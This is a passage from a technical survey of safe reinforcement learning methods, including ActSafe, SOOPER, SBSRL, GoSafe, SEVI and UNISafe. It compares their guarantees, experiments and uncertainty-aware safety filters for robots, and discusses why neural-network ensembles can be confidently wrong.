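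Three recent methods settle the conflict differently. All three use the average kind of constraint from the introduction. Let J_r(π, f) be the expected total reward of policy π under dynamics f, and J_c(π, f) its expected total cost. After n episodes, the learner has a mean prediction μₙ and a standard deviation σₙ for each coordinate of the next state, and Fₙ is the set of all dynamics inside the resulting confidence bounds. A policy is certified as safe if it stays within the budget d even under the worst plausible dynamics:

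max over f ∈ Fₙ of J_c(π, f) ≤ d.

### Why optimism is not enough

The usual remedy for too little exploration is optimism, which means choosing the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable plausible dynamics. If those dynamics are close to the truth, the learner earns a high reward. If not, it earns less than expected, uses the result to correct its model, and tries the next promising policy.

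Optimism about reward can fail when the safe set has to grow. Suppose a delivery drone has three possible routes. Route A is certified as safe and earns a reward of 5. Route B is also certified and earns between 2 and 4. Route C would earn 10, but the model cannot yet rule out a crash there, and only data from route B would settle the question. An optimistic learner compares the best possible rewards of the two certified routes, 5 and 4, and always flies route A. Route B is worth flying only because it would show whether route C is safe, and an optimistic estimate of route B's reward does not include the value of that information.

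SafeOpt avoids this problem by measuring at expanders, but it works with a list of individual settings. A neural network policy has too many parameters for such a list.

### ActSafe explores first and earns reward later

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, separate the goals in time. For a fixed number of episodes, their algorithm ignores reward and looks for the safe policy with the most uncertain trajectory:

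maximise E[ Σ ‖σₙ(xₜ, uₜ)‖ ] over π and f ∈ Fₙ, subject to max over f' ∈ Fₙ of J_c(π, f') ≤ d.

The algorithm uses the length of the vector σₙ as a proxy for predictive entropy. Data from trajectories collected in the first phase shrink Fₙ, which lowers the worst-case cost of other policies and lets the learner certify more of them as safe. In the second phase, the algorithm maximises J_r(π, f) under the same constraint. In both phases, the objective is optimistic about the dynamics and the constraint is pessimistic.

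With GP dynamics and a known limit on their norm, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. After enough exploration, the final policy is within ε of the best one the learner can reach by certifying policies step by step. The theorem gives little indication of how long that takes in practice. The number of episodes it requires grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode, so doubling T multiplies that number by at least 64. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a minimum reward during the first phase.

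As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with GPs on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole. After ten episodes of exploration, the learner used its learned model to plan a swing-up. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring, whereas both a version that applied the constraint only to the mean model and OPAX, an exploration algorithm that ignores safety, did. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either alternative achieved.

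For control from camera images, ActSafe replaces the GP with an ensemble of neural networks. It was tested in ten repetitions on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gym, a simulated benchmark. ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three earlier algorithms and earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. As with Dyna-SAuR, these results exclude the initial data, here a warm-up of 200,000 steps (less than 5% of the data) in which unsafe behaviour was not penalised.

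The exploration phase helped most when rewards were rare. In three tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version that pursued reward from the start, and it exceeded the budget only once. On a cart-and-pole task with similarly rare rewards, the model learned too little from random actions, even though they were not restricted to safe ones.

### SOOPER adds a bonus and keeps a conservative policy in reserve

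SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, pursues all three goals in every episode. It starts from a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly, which the designer might train in a simulator or on old data. A new policy controls the machine for as long as the prior policy could still take over within the budget. At each step, the algorithm checks whether

c + γᵗ Q(xₜ, uₜ) < d.

Here c is the discounted cost so far, and γ is the discount factor. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. The algorithm makes this estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for model uncertainty to the cost of every step.

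Suppose the budget is 10, the drone has already used 4, and discounting is negligible. If Q is 5 for the next action, the total is 9 and the new policy continues. If Q is 7, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over.

The learner trains the new policy in simulation, where an episode ends as soon as this check fails. It then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more by itself. Its objective is

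maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( r̃(xₜ, uₜ) + λ ‖σₙ(xₜ, uₜ)‖ ) ],

where r̃ is the reward with this change at the end of the episode, and λ sets the size of the bonus for uncertainty. The bonus draws the policy towards data that improve its estimate of the reward and towards data that reduce the pessimism in Q. Since the check handles safety, the objective has no constraint, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise it.

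If the model's bounds are valid, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Wendl and colleagues also bound the regret, the gap between the reward of the best safe policy and the reward the learner earns. Total regret over N episodes grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) √N, where Γ is the maximum information gain, so the average regret per episode tends to zero if Γ grows slowly enough. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, this bound includes the reward lost while learning.

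However, the regret bound describes only the very long run. For a squared-exponential kernel with three inputs, such as a pendulum's angle, speed and torque, Γ may grow like (ln N)⁴. The bound on the average regret then starts to fall only after more than 100 billion episodes. The theory also requires that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's. This is hard to meet in states the prior policy would normally never visit.

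In simulation, SOOPER started from prior policies trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It stayed within the cost budget on all five tasks, with five repetitions each, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. Wendl and colleagues estimated costs by averaging over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the budget. They then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller sent commands 60 times a second, and the prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout learning.

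### SBSRL requires a minimum amount of learning

Vignola and colleagues object that a bonus needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the learner explores too little, and if it is too large, the learner wastes time in irrelevant places. Their algorithm, SBSRL, turns exploration into a constraint:

maximise J_r(π, μₙ)

subject to J_c(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model fᵐ,

and E[ Σ ‖σₙ(xₜ, uₜ)‖ ] ≥ κ,

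where Δ is a safety margin and κ is the least total uncertainty an episode must encounter. The algorithm calculates the last expectation with the mean model. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets the minimum, the last constraint changes nothing. If it does not, the learner must choose a more informative policy, but gives up no more reward than necessary.

Suppose the drone can choose among three flight plans, all certified as safe.

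| Flight plan | Predicted reward | Total uncertainty | Reward + 0.8 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Short detour | 9 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Far corner | 4 | 8 | 10.4 |

ActSafe would pick the far corner in its exploration phase. A bonus selects the direct route with λ = 0.4, the detour with λ = 0.8, and the far corner with λ = 1.2. SBSRL selects the detour with κ = 2, but κ = 1 permits the direct route and κ = 4 requires going to the far corner. Unlike λ, κ does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the engineer multiplied all rewards by ten, a bonus with λ = 0.8 would switch to the direct route, while SBSRL with κ = 2 would still choose the detour.

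The minimum also determines when SBSRL stops exploring. Once no safe policy would encounter that much uncertainty, the algorithm maximises reward under the safety constraint alone. The theorems guarantee, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, that the expected cost is within budget in every episode, that exploration ends after finitely many episodes, and that the final policy is nearly the best within a reachable set.

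The constants in these theorems are too strict to use directly. For example, an episode might have 100 steps, two state variables, costs of at most 1 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the best sampled model may be wrong by 0.001, the required margin Δ is 141, but the episode's total cost can't exceed 100. A smaller margin requires a more accurate sampled model and, by the sampling bound described earlier, many more samples. Vignola and colleagues instead used 30 samples, treated κ as a setting to tune, and found by experiment that a small margin was enough. They warn that if κ is very high, no safe policy can meet it and exploration stops almost immediately.

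In five repetitions each of swing-up tasks for a pendulum and a cart with a pole, SBSRL with GPs satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the mean model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

The main GP experiments drew a fresh sample at every time step, which the theory does not cover. Vignola and colleagues compared this shortcut with the sampling method from the theorems and found similar rewards and no constraint violations with either. A third method, which draws new functions after every episode, caused small violations on the cart.

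For larger problems, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five networks and has no guarantee. On five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, it kept to the budget and earned more reward than SOOPER. Andreas Krause and As co-wrote all three papers, so these comparisons do not come from independent groups.

Vignola and colleagues also ran SBSRL on a race car at 60 Hz. They gave the model a short history of measurements and commands, totaling 45 numbers, to compensate for delays in the motors and the motion-capture system. They first trained the model on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving. Over three repetitions of 75 episodes, SBSRL improved on that policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget. The version that used only the ensemble's average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

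The cost in this test was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 was set to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL and the other two methods bound the expected total cost of an episode, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still occasionally hit an obstacle. The published results are averages over the three repetitions, which can hide a single bad episode.

### Safe regions that cautious steps cannot reach

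ActSafe and SBSRL look for the best policy they can reach, which may not be the best safe policy. Suppose the drone is safe at gains up to 1.6 and between 2.2 and 2.6, but oscillates dangerously between those two regions. The best gain is 2.4 and the safe seed is 1.2. A slope limit certifies an interval around each measured gain. If the limit is correct, no certified interval can stretch from the first safe region to the second, because it would include the unsafe gains between them. The same holds with several parameters, because every straight line from one region to the other passes through unsafe settings.

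The theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL reflect this limit. SBSRL's near-optimality result, like the exploration theorem of Prajapat and colleagues, covers only policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Every policy on the path must stay below the budget by a certain margin. Vignola and colleagues point out that this margin can split a region in two, so a more accurate model would close some gaps. SOOPER's regret bound has no such restriction and compares the learner with the best safe policy overall. However, it depends on the demanding assumption that, from every state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's.

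A machine that moves from state to state can use a safe state only if it can also enter and leave it safely. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a rover on a grid that knows how it moves but not which cells are safe. The paper's algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, certifies a cell only if the rover can reach it from certified cells and get back. Like ActSafe, it explores first and pursues reward later, but it gives a stricter guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. It replaces the GP with averages of nearby measurements, which it can update in constant time. It needs a known slope limit and more measurements than a GP.

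Murali and colleagues tested it on a map of real Martian terrain with 40 × 40 cells, where slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. It had no violations and finished exploring in 0.8 seconds, while a GP-based method had one violation and took 10.7 seconds. They also report that it certified 1,979 safe cells, nearly three times as many as the GP method, but that count cannot be right because the map has only 1,600 cells.

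### Testing distant settings with a backup ready

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across the gap for machines that someone can rescue in the middle of an experiment. SafeOpt treats each experiment as a single event that is either safe or unsafe. But a pendulum with a bad controller takes time to fall, and a good controller can often still catch it. GoSafe therefore learns which controller settings are safe from which starting states. It works in three stages:

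1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the first safe region of settings.
2. It varies the starting state as well, and so learns from which states a known controller can keep the system safe.
3. It tries settings that it has not certified, starting from a state where a backup controller works. If the system approaches the edge of the states from which a backup can save it, the backup takes over.

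If a trial in the third stage ends without a rescue, GoSafe adds the new setting to the safe set and returns to the first stage to explore the region around it. If the backup had to rescue the system, GoSafe records the setting and may retry it after finding more states from which a rescue is possible.

With valid confidence bounds, GoSafe avoids all violations with probability at least 1 − δ. It finds the best safe setting overall only if the system never reaches the edge of the recoverable states under that setting. A safe controller that swings widely before settling could still trigger the backup every time.

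Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, adjusting two of the controller's gains. The arm and the pendulum each had to stay within 90 degrees of their target positions. The pendulum moves quickly, and the system measured its state only 50 times a second, so the backup had to act early. It took over when the model could no longer ensure that the system would stay at least one radian (57 degrees) from the limits.

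SafeOpt stayed in the region where it began. GoSafe spent 20 experiments there, then 100 on different starting states, and then searched more widely. The backup cut most of these later trials short, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pendulum never fell. A third algorithm, expected improvement with constraints (EIC), only discourages likely violations. In two runs, it found a similarly good controller after 28 and 18 experiments, 10 and 7 of which failed.

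The comparison with EIC shows what the backup prevents, although EIC also assumed a length scale ten times longer, which helped it search faster. GoSafe needed well over 100 more experiments than SafeOpt for a small improvement. It also used a fixed β of 3, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The approach helps only on machines whose failures develop slowly enough for the backup to interrupt them.

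### Where exploration stops

Even within one connected region, a learner may have to stop before it has found everything safe. A better model lets it certify more states and actions as safe, and data from those improve the model. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that this process converges to a point where neither the model nor the certified region can improve further.

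In their analysis, the dynamics have no noise. For every state and action, the model lists all the next states that are still possible. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraints and from which every possible next state again has an action in the zone. A system that starts in the zone can therefore stay in it forever. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model.
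2. It collects data throughout the zone, replaces each list there with the one true next state, and uses a slope limit L to shorten the lists outside the zone.

For example, the learner may have observed that one action leads to position 5. For a second action at distance 1 from the first, the model still allows positions 4 to 8. If L = 1.73, the second result must lie within 1.73 of the first, so only positions 4, 5 and 6 remain possible, whereas if L = 4, all five positions do.

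With finitely many states and actions, the process must end, because the lists can only get shorter and the zone can only grow. Yang and colleagues call this end point the equilibrium of safe exploration. SBSRL similarly stops when no certified policy would provide enough information. At the equilibrium, the model may still be uncertain outside the zone, and the zone may be much smaller than the one a perfect model would give.

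Shortening the lists as far as logically possible is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm checks the lists only in pairs. Yang and colleagues tested it on three small simulated systems: a double integrator (a point whose acceleration the controller sets), a pendulum, and a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. It violated no constraints, but the share of the true feasible zone it found varied greatly.

| System | Setting | Share of true zone found |
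|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Standard, L = 1.73 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.00 | 1.1% |
| Double integrator | No area where the model starts out exact | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | Standard, L = 3 | 52% |
| Pendulum | L = 4 | 8.6% |
| Pendulum | Less accurate initial model | 10% |
| Unicycle | Standard | 96% |

Overestimating the double integrator's slope by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. On the pendulum, it is unclear how much of the missing half lies beyond the equilibrium and how much the algorithm lost by checking only pairs. The tests also favoured the learner, because each initial list was centred on the true next state and the learner could start an experiment in any state it chose.

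Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the zone reaches a reasonable size, but never below the true value. An engineer would have trouble following this advice safely because the dynamics may change faster just outside the zone, where the learner has never been. This is also why data cannot confirm a limit on the norm.

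## Overriding a robot's action when the safety prediction is uncertain

Most filters described so far use quantities such as position, speed and tilt, for which a designer can set limits. A robot arm that pulls a block out of a stack relies mainly on camera images, and nobody has a formula for calculating from an image how close the stack is to collapsing. But people can label recordings of failures, and a neural network can learn from them which actions lead to failure.

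*Recovery RL* (2020) used such predictions to switch between two policies. The task policy only maximizes reward, and the recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely and guides the robot back to safety. Because the switch depends only on the predicted risk, the recovery policy doesn't take over if the network wrongly predicts a low risk, which can happen in situations unlike any in the recordings. Newer methods therefore let the robot carry out a proposed action only if the predicted risk is low and the prediction is certain enough.

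### A critic that estimates risk and uncertainty together

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies this rule to a robot that learns on real hardware. The method has a task policy that learns by trial and error, a recovery policy trained beforehand, and a safety critic network that rates each proposed action before the robot carries it out.

The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. For each recorded step, its training target is

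y = c + (1 − c) γ Q(x', u'),

where c is 1 if the step violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, Q(x', u') is the critic's current estimate for the next state and action, and γ = 0.99. The target passes information about a failure back to the actions that led to it. A violation that is certain to happen k steps later gives a risk of 0.99ᵏ. In the hardware experiment below, the robot acts ten times a second and the risk threshold is 0.65. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore trigger a recovery about four seconds before a certain violation.

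An ordinary critic outputs only the risk. SEVI's evidential critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. It first converts the target to z = ln(y/(1 − y)), which can take any value, and treats z as a noisy measurement whose mean and noise variance are both unknown. The best estimate of the mean is m, and the other three numbers describe the remaining uncertainty. From them, SEVI computes

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1)).

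Here β/(α − 1) is the expected noise variance, and ν acts like the number of measurements behind the estimate. Suppose two actions both have m = −1.4, which is a risk of 20%, and an expected noise variance of 1. If ν is 10 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, their epistemic variances are 0.1 and 2. With an uncertainty threshold of 0.45, SEVI permits the first action and overrides the second.

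No label in the data gives the right value of ν. Training rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the observed targets and adds a penalty proportional to

|z − m| (2ν + α),

which discourages high values of ν where the estimate is poor. Researchers dispute how well a network trained this way can measure its own ignorance. Its practical advantage over an ensemble is speed. On the hardware task, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds to rate an action, while an ensemble of five critics took 8.2. Either would have been fast enough for this robot, which has 100 milliseconds between actions.

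If the predicted risk or epistemic variance of the task policy's proposed action reaches its threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on 200 recordings of a person steering the robot away from near-failures by remote control. Training rewards it for lowering the predicted risk and keeps it close to the recorded movements. The task policy regains control once the risk and variance of its proposed actions are both below their thresholds.

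Shithil and Liu set the two thresholds before learning began. They chose the pair that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones in 50 successful and 50 failed runs kept out of training. Changing both thresholds by 20% shifted the final success rate on the hardware task by less than 5%.

### Learning to insert a USB plug

In the hardware experiment, a robot arm had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a slot on a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions, and the table gives averages over them.

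| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 71% | 56 |
| Penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery when risk is high, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| Recovery when risk is high, evidential critic | 66% | 32 |
| Recovery when risk or uncertainty is high (SEVI) | 83% | 15 |

SEVI still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes, but this was less than half the rate of either method based only on risk. All three methods with recovery used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from better decisions about when to use it. A further experiment kept the critic and thresholds fixed and only switched the uncertainty test on or off. Turning the test on reduced unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the robot had to recover from unwanted contact, and from 33 to 15 when it had to free itself after getting stuck.

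The benefit was smaller in simulation, where adding the uncertainty test reduced unsafe events by 34% when the robot stacked blocks and by 14% when it placed a nut on a peg. Across the three tasks, the combined rule also had 31% fewer unsafe events than a rule that used only uncertainty.

SEVI's critic detected 82% of unsafe trajectories under familiar conditions, but only 57% after Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. An ensemble detected 43% under the changed conditions.

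The version without the uncertainty test detected 54% of unsafe trajectories under the changed conditions, so the test seems to have added little where it should have helped most. That version also raised false alarms on 36% of safe trajectories, compared with 9% for the full method. Adding the test as a second trigger to the same critic can only produce more alarms, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their thresholds or training.

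There is better evidence that the critic's uncertainty reflects a lack of data. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck in one narrow part of the motherboard. Critics trained on more recordings had lower uncertainty on 50 new recordings from the same place.

### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces UNISafe, a method that predicts further ahead by using a world model to simulate possible futures without moving the robot. The world model is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes that state.

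A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled recordings, is negative when the latent state z is a failure. The safety value of a state is then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions u of V(z') },

where z' is the next state. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot would have on the safest path from z. If it is negative, no sequence of actions avoids failure in the model. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate V and a fallback policy that picks the action with the highest safety value.

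Errors in the world model carry over to V. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose training data contain no examples of it entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulates the car driving in, the car jumps to a safe place elsewhere, so V wrongly rates the action as safe. UNISafe checks whether the model is too uncertain about the state and action that led to the predicted state. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss the mistake, because the car's new position looks normal.

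It does this with an ensemble of networks that predict the next latent state. As in the introduction, it measures their disagreement, D, as the epistemic part of the predictive entropy, but it uses a variant called Rényi entropy, which gives an exact formula for D when the networks' predictions are Gaussian. For the four networks that predicted the drone's movement in the previous example, D is 0.12 in the familiar part of the room and 0.69 in the unfamiliar part.

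Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to choose the threshold ε for D, using recordings from the same source as the training data. Their hardware experiment used 30 such recordings. For each one, they found the level of disagreement that only 10% of its steps exceeded. They then set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. At least 90% of new recordings from the same source should then have no more than 10% of their steps above ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

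UNISafe treats any step with D above ε as a failure by replacing ℓ with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − D) },

where κ is a positive constant. V therefore also takes future disagreement into account, and the fallback policy learns to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar states. SEVI's recovery policy, in contrast, is trained only to reduce the predicted risk. If even the fallback action leads to too much disagreement, UNISafe can halt the robot and wait for a person.

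Seo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to remove the middle block from a stack of three. They ran each filter from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that does not separate out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

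The last row shows why a filter should separate uncertainty caused by the model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty caused by noise. The measure that combines them prevented slightly more failures, but more than a quarter of its runs ended in neither success nor failure.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had knocked over the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with a filter that recognised only known failures. Every recording ended in a collapse, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe would stop a robot that was doing well. A person playing by remote control could still make careful moves while UNISafe was running.

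UNISafe helps most when the training data contain few failures. In a test with a simulated car, Seo and colleagues first trained on a thousand recordings of an expert driver who avoided every dangerous state. With only this data, a filter for known failures classified states no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 50%, while UNISafe reached 84%. After they added a thousand recordings of random driving, both reached 97%.

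### Adjusting caution to observed errors

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same error. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agree, so UNISafe's score stays below its threshold until the car hits an obstacle.

An earlier method also failed this test, although it adjusts its threshold as the robot moves. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) compares the safety value predicted for an action with an updated value computed one step later. If the predictions were often too optimistic, the paper's filter, ACoFi, becomes more cautious. In a simulated driving task, 140 of every thousand steps had a negative safety value with a fixed threshold, compared with 20 with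 the strictest version of ACoFi. The car reached an average of 1.2 goals with the fixed threshold, 0.8 with ACoFi and 5.9 without any filter.

But the same learned value function supplies both the prediction and the update, as well as the count of unsafe steps. If it has learned from a faulty world model, the two values can agree while the car is heading for an obstacle. Cao and Bansal therefore compare the world model's predictions with what the camera shows. At each step, their filter does the following:

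1. It computes the latent state z from the new image and measures its distance e from the state the model had predicted.
2. It counts a miss if e is larger than the current radius q, and updates a working miss rate r by r ← r + λ(0.2 − miss), where miss is 1 or 0.
3. It sets q to the value that a share 1 − r of the recorded errors do not exceed, up to a fixed limit.
4. It searches all latent states within q of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and uses the safety policy if that value is too low.

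With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers r from 0.20 to 0.16, so the radius moves from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. Each step without a miss raises r by 0.01. When the car enters the slippery zone, the prediction errors jump and the radius grows. The worst safety value within that radius then falls, and the filter steers the car away in time.

The update resembles SAFE-BOCP's adjustment of β, but it controls how often prediction errors exceed the radius, not how often accidents happen. With the settings from Cao and Bansal's simulated arm experiment, their theorem limits the share of steps with such errors to 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T over T steps, with probability at least 95%. Over 100 steps, that limit is 47%. The theorem also assumes that new trajectories resemble the recordings used to set the limit on q, which may not be true once the safety policy intervenes. The filter can adapt only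 after it observes an error, although it starts with the largest permitted radius.

Cao and Bansal first tested their adaptive filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, it had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the alternatives. When they created larger errors by delaying the images or changing the model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and kept using its fallback policy until the robot stalled. Their filter had the highest success rate and fewer failures than ACoFi.

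In 480 hardware runs, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each run replayed a recorded trajectory under one of four filters. All four filters prevented many failures under ordinary conditions. When the dustpan jerked suddenly, UNISafe and the adaptive filter still did well, while ACoFi and the filter for known failures did not. When the images were ten steps old, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter. The search for the worst state raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, still within the 67 available.

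### What the methods need in advance

| | SEVI, USB plug | UNISafe, Jenga | Adaptive filter, tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure examples | Recordings with the first unsafe moment marked by hand | 90 failures among 720 recordings | 150 failures among 500 recordings |
| Recovery demonstrations | 200 | None | None |
| Calibration data | 50 successful and 50 failed runs | 30 recordings | 30 recordings |

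All three methods learn from past failures, so they require either recordings of the robot failing or someone willing to let it fail. This is reasonable when only a wooden tower or a tomato is at risk, but not when a single failure would destroy the machine.

SEVI takes the most human effort because someone has to demonstrate recoveries from near-failures. The other two methods learn their fallback policies inside the world model, so they don't need these demonstrations. But an error in the model can affect both the decision to intervene and the fallback action.

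SEVI is also the only one of the three tested while the robot was learning its task. The tests of UNISafe and the adaptive filter used a human operator, replayed recordings or policies that had finished training. Shithil and Liu did not compare SEVI with either, so it is unclear which would work best during exploration.

### How false alarms slow learning

A safety filter need not make the final policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner trained and used with a perfect filter can do as well as the best safe policy. A perfect filter overrides an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer guaranteed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter even helped a drifting vehicle learn faster and earn more reward.

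Making a learned safety filter miss fewer dangerous actions usually makes it reject more safe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how often filters reject safe actions in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. They built filters on three latent states and set each to miss about 2% of dangerous actions.

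| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Dangers from the block missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 30% | 39% | 15% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 32% | 12% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% | 3% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but in other runs it often hit a wall or the block. About 17% of the recorded actions were dangerous, so roughly 60% of the first filter's interventions on such data would be false alarms.

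The first two filters did badly because their latent states contained little information about the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter gave the same output for both scenes in every pair, while the third distinguished 86% of the pairs. If two situations have the same latent state, a filter that blocks an action where it is dangerous must also block it where it is safe. A better threshold cannot fix this, and Cao and Bansal's comparison of latent states cannot reveal an obstacle that neither state represents.

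When a robot is still learning, a false alarm also reduces the data it collects. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a missed emergency stop only weakens the signal to avoid an action, whereas a needless stop ends the run, so the robot never observes what would have followed. If each step has a 5% chance of a needless stop, fewer than 1% of runs get past 100 steps.

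SEVI's recovery policy lets the run continue, so a false alarm wastes less time. But the robot does not find out what the rejected action would have done, and the recovery itself can go wrong. *SafeExplorer* (2026) states that combining safety with reward is hardest when the recovery policy is unreliable.

Overriding the robot more often does not always slow learning. In one representative USB session, SEVI reached 84% success after 175 minutes, while the method with an ordinary risk critic reached 69%. The robot switched repeatedly between its two policies early on, but SEVI intervened less as the task policy improved.

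The uncertainty test can still permanently block useful experiments. SEVI trains its critic before the robot starts learning, so a safe action that the critic does not recognise stays forbidden unless someone collects more examples and retrains it. Seo and colleagues suggest that a future version of UNISafe could use its uncertainty as a reward for careful exploration, so that the robot gathers the data its world model lacks.

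## When neural networks are certain and wrong

Infoprop, UPSi, SEVI and UNISafe all rely on a neural network's predictions being accurate wherever its epistemic uncertainty is low. So do the ensemble versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL. The uncertainty estimate cannot confirm that the predictions are accurate, because it is low whenever the networks agree, even if they agree on a wrong answer.

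### Five networks with the same bias

Suppose the drone is flying towards a wall 1.4 m away, and five networks predict how far it will move in the next second. Nearly all their training data come from the middle of the room, and the air behaves differently near the wall. The networks predict 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 m, each with a noise variance of 0.04. The drone will actually move 1.5 m on average.

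The variance of the five predictions is only 0.0002. UPSi's measure of certainty, the share of the variance due to noise, is therefore 0.04/0.0402 = 0.995, above every threshold in its experiments. Infoprop's entropy is 2.5 bits, compared with 5.2 bits in the familiar part of the room. Both methods would classify the action as certain, but the real chance of hitting the wall is 69%, compared with the model's prediction of 2.3%.

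If f is the true average movement, μᵢ is the prediction of network i and μ is the average prediction, the networks' average squared error has two parts:

average of (μᵢ − f)² = variance of the μᵢ + (μ − f)².

In the example, this is 0.2502 = 0.0002 + 0.25. Disagreement measures only the first term, 0.0002, which is less than 0.1% of the error. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help, because their predictions would also be close to 1.00.

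Networks can share a bias because they have the same architecture, similar training data and the same penalties for complicated functions. Model exploitation adds to the danger by drawing the policy towards the resulting errors.

### When the model counts its bias as noise

Collecting data near the wall should correct the bias, but it may not if the networks' training favours functions that are too smooth. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show this on a one-input curve. The curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise for inputs below 0.4, and is smooth and noisy above 0.4. Their ensemble had training data below 0.4 but failed to follow the oscillations. Its estimates of epistemic uncertainty there were low, and its estimates of noise were far too high.

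The training rule for probabilistic ensembles explains the error. Under this rule, the best noise variance for each network is its average squared error, which includes any bias the network cannot remove. If the drone's networks keep predicting 1.00 m near the wall, their noise variance will rise from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. UPSi's certainty then rises to 0.999, so the new data make the model look more trustworthy. A check based on total uncertainty does a little better, raising the predicted chance of a collision from 2.3% to 23%, but this is still only a third of the true value.

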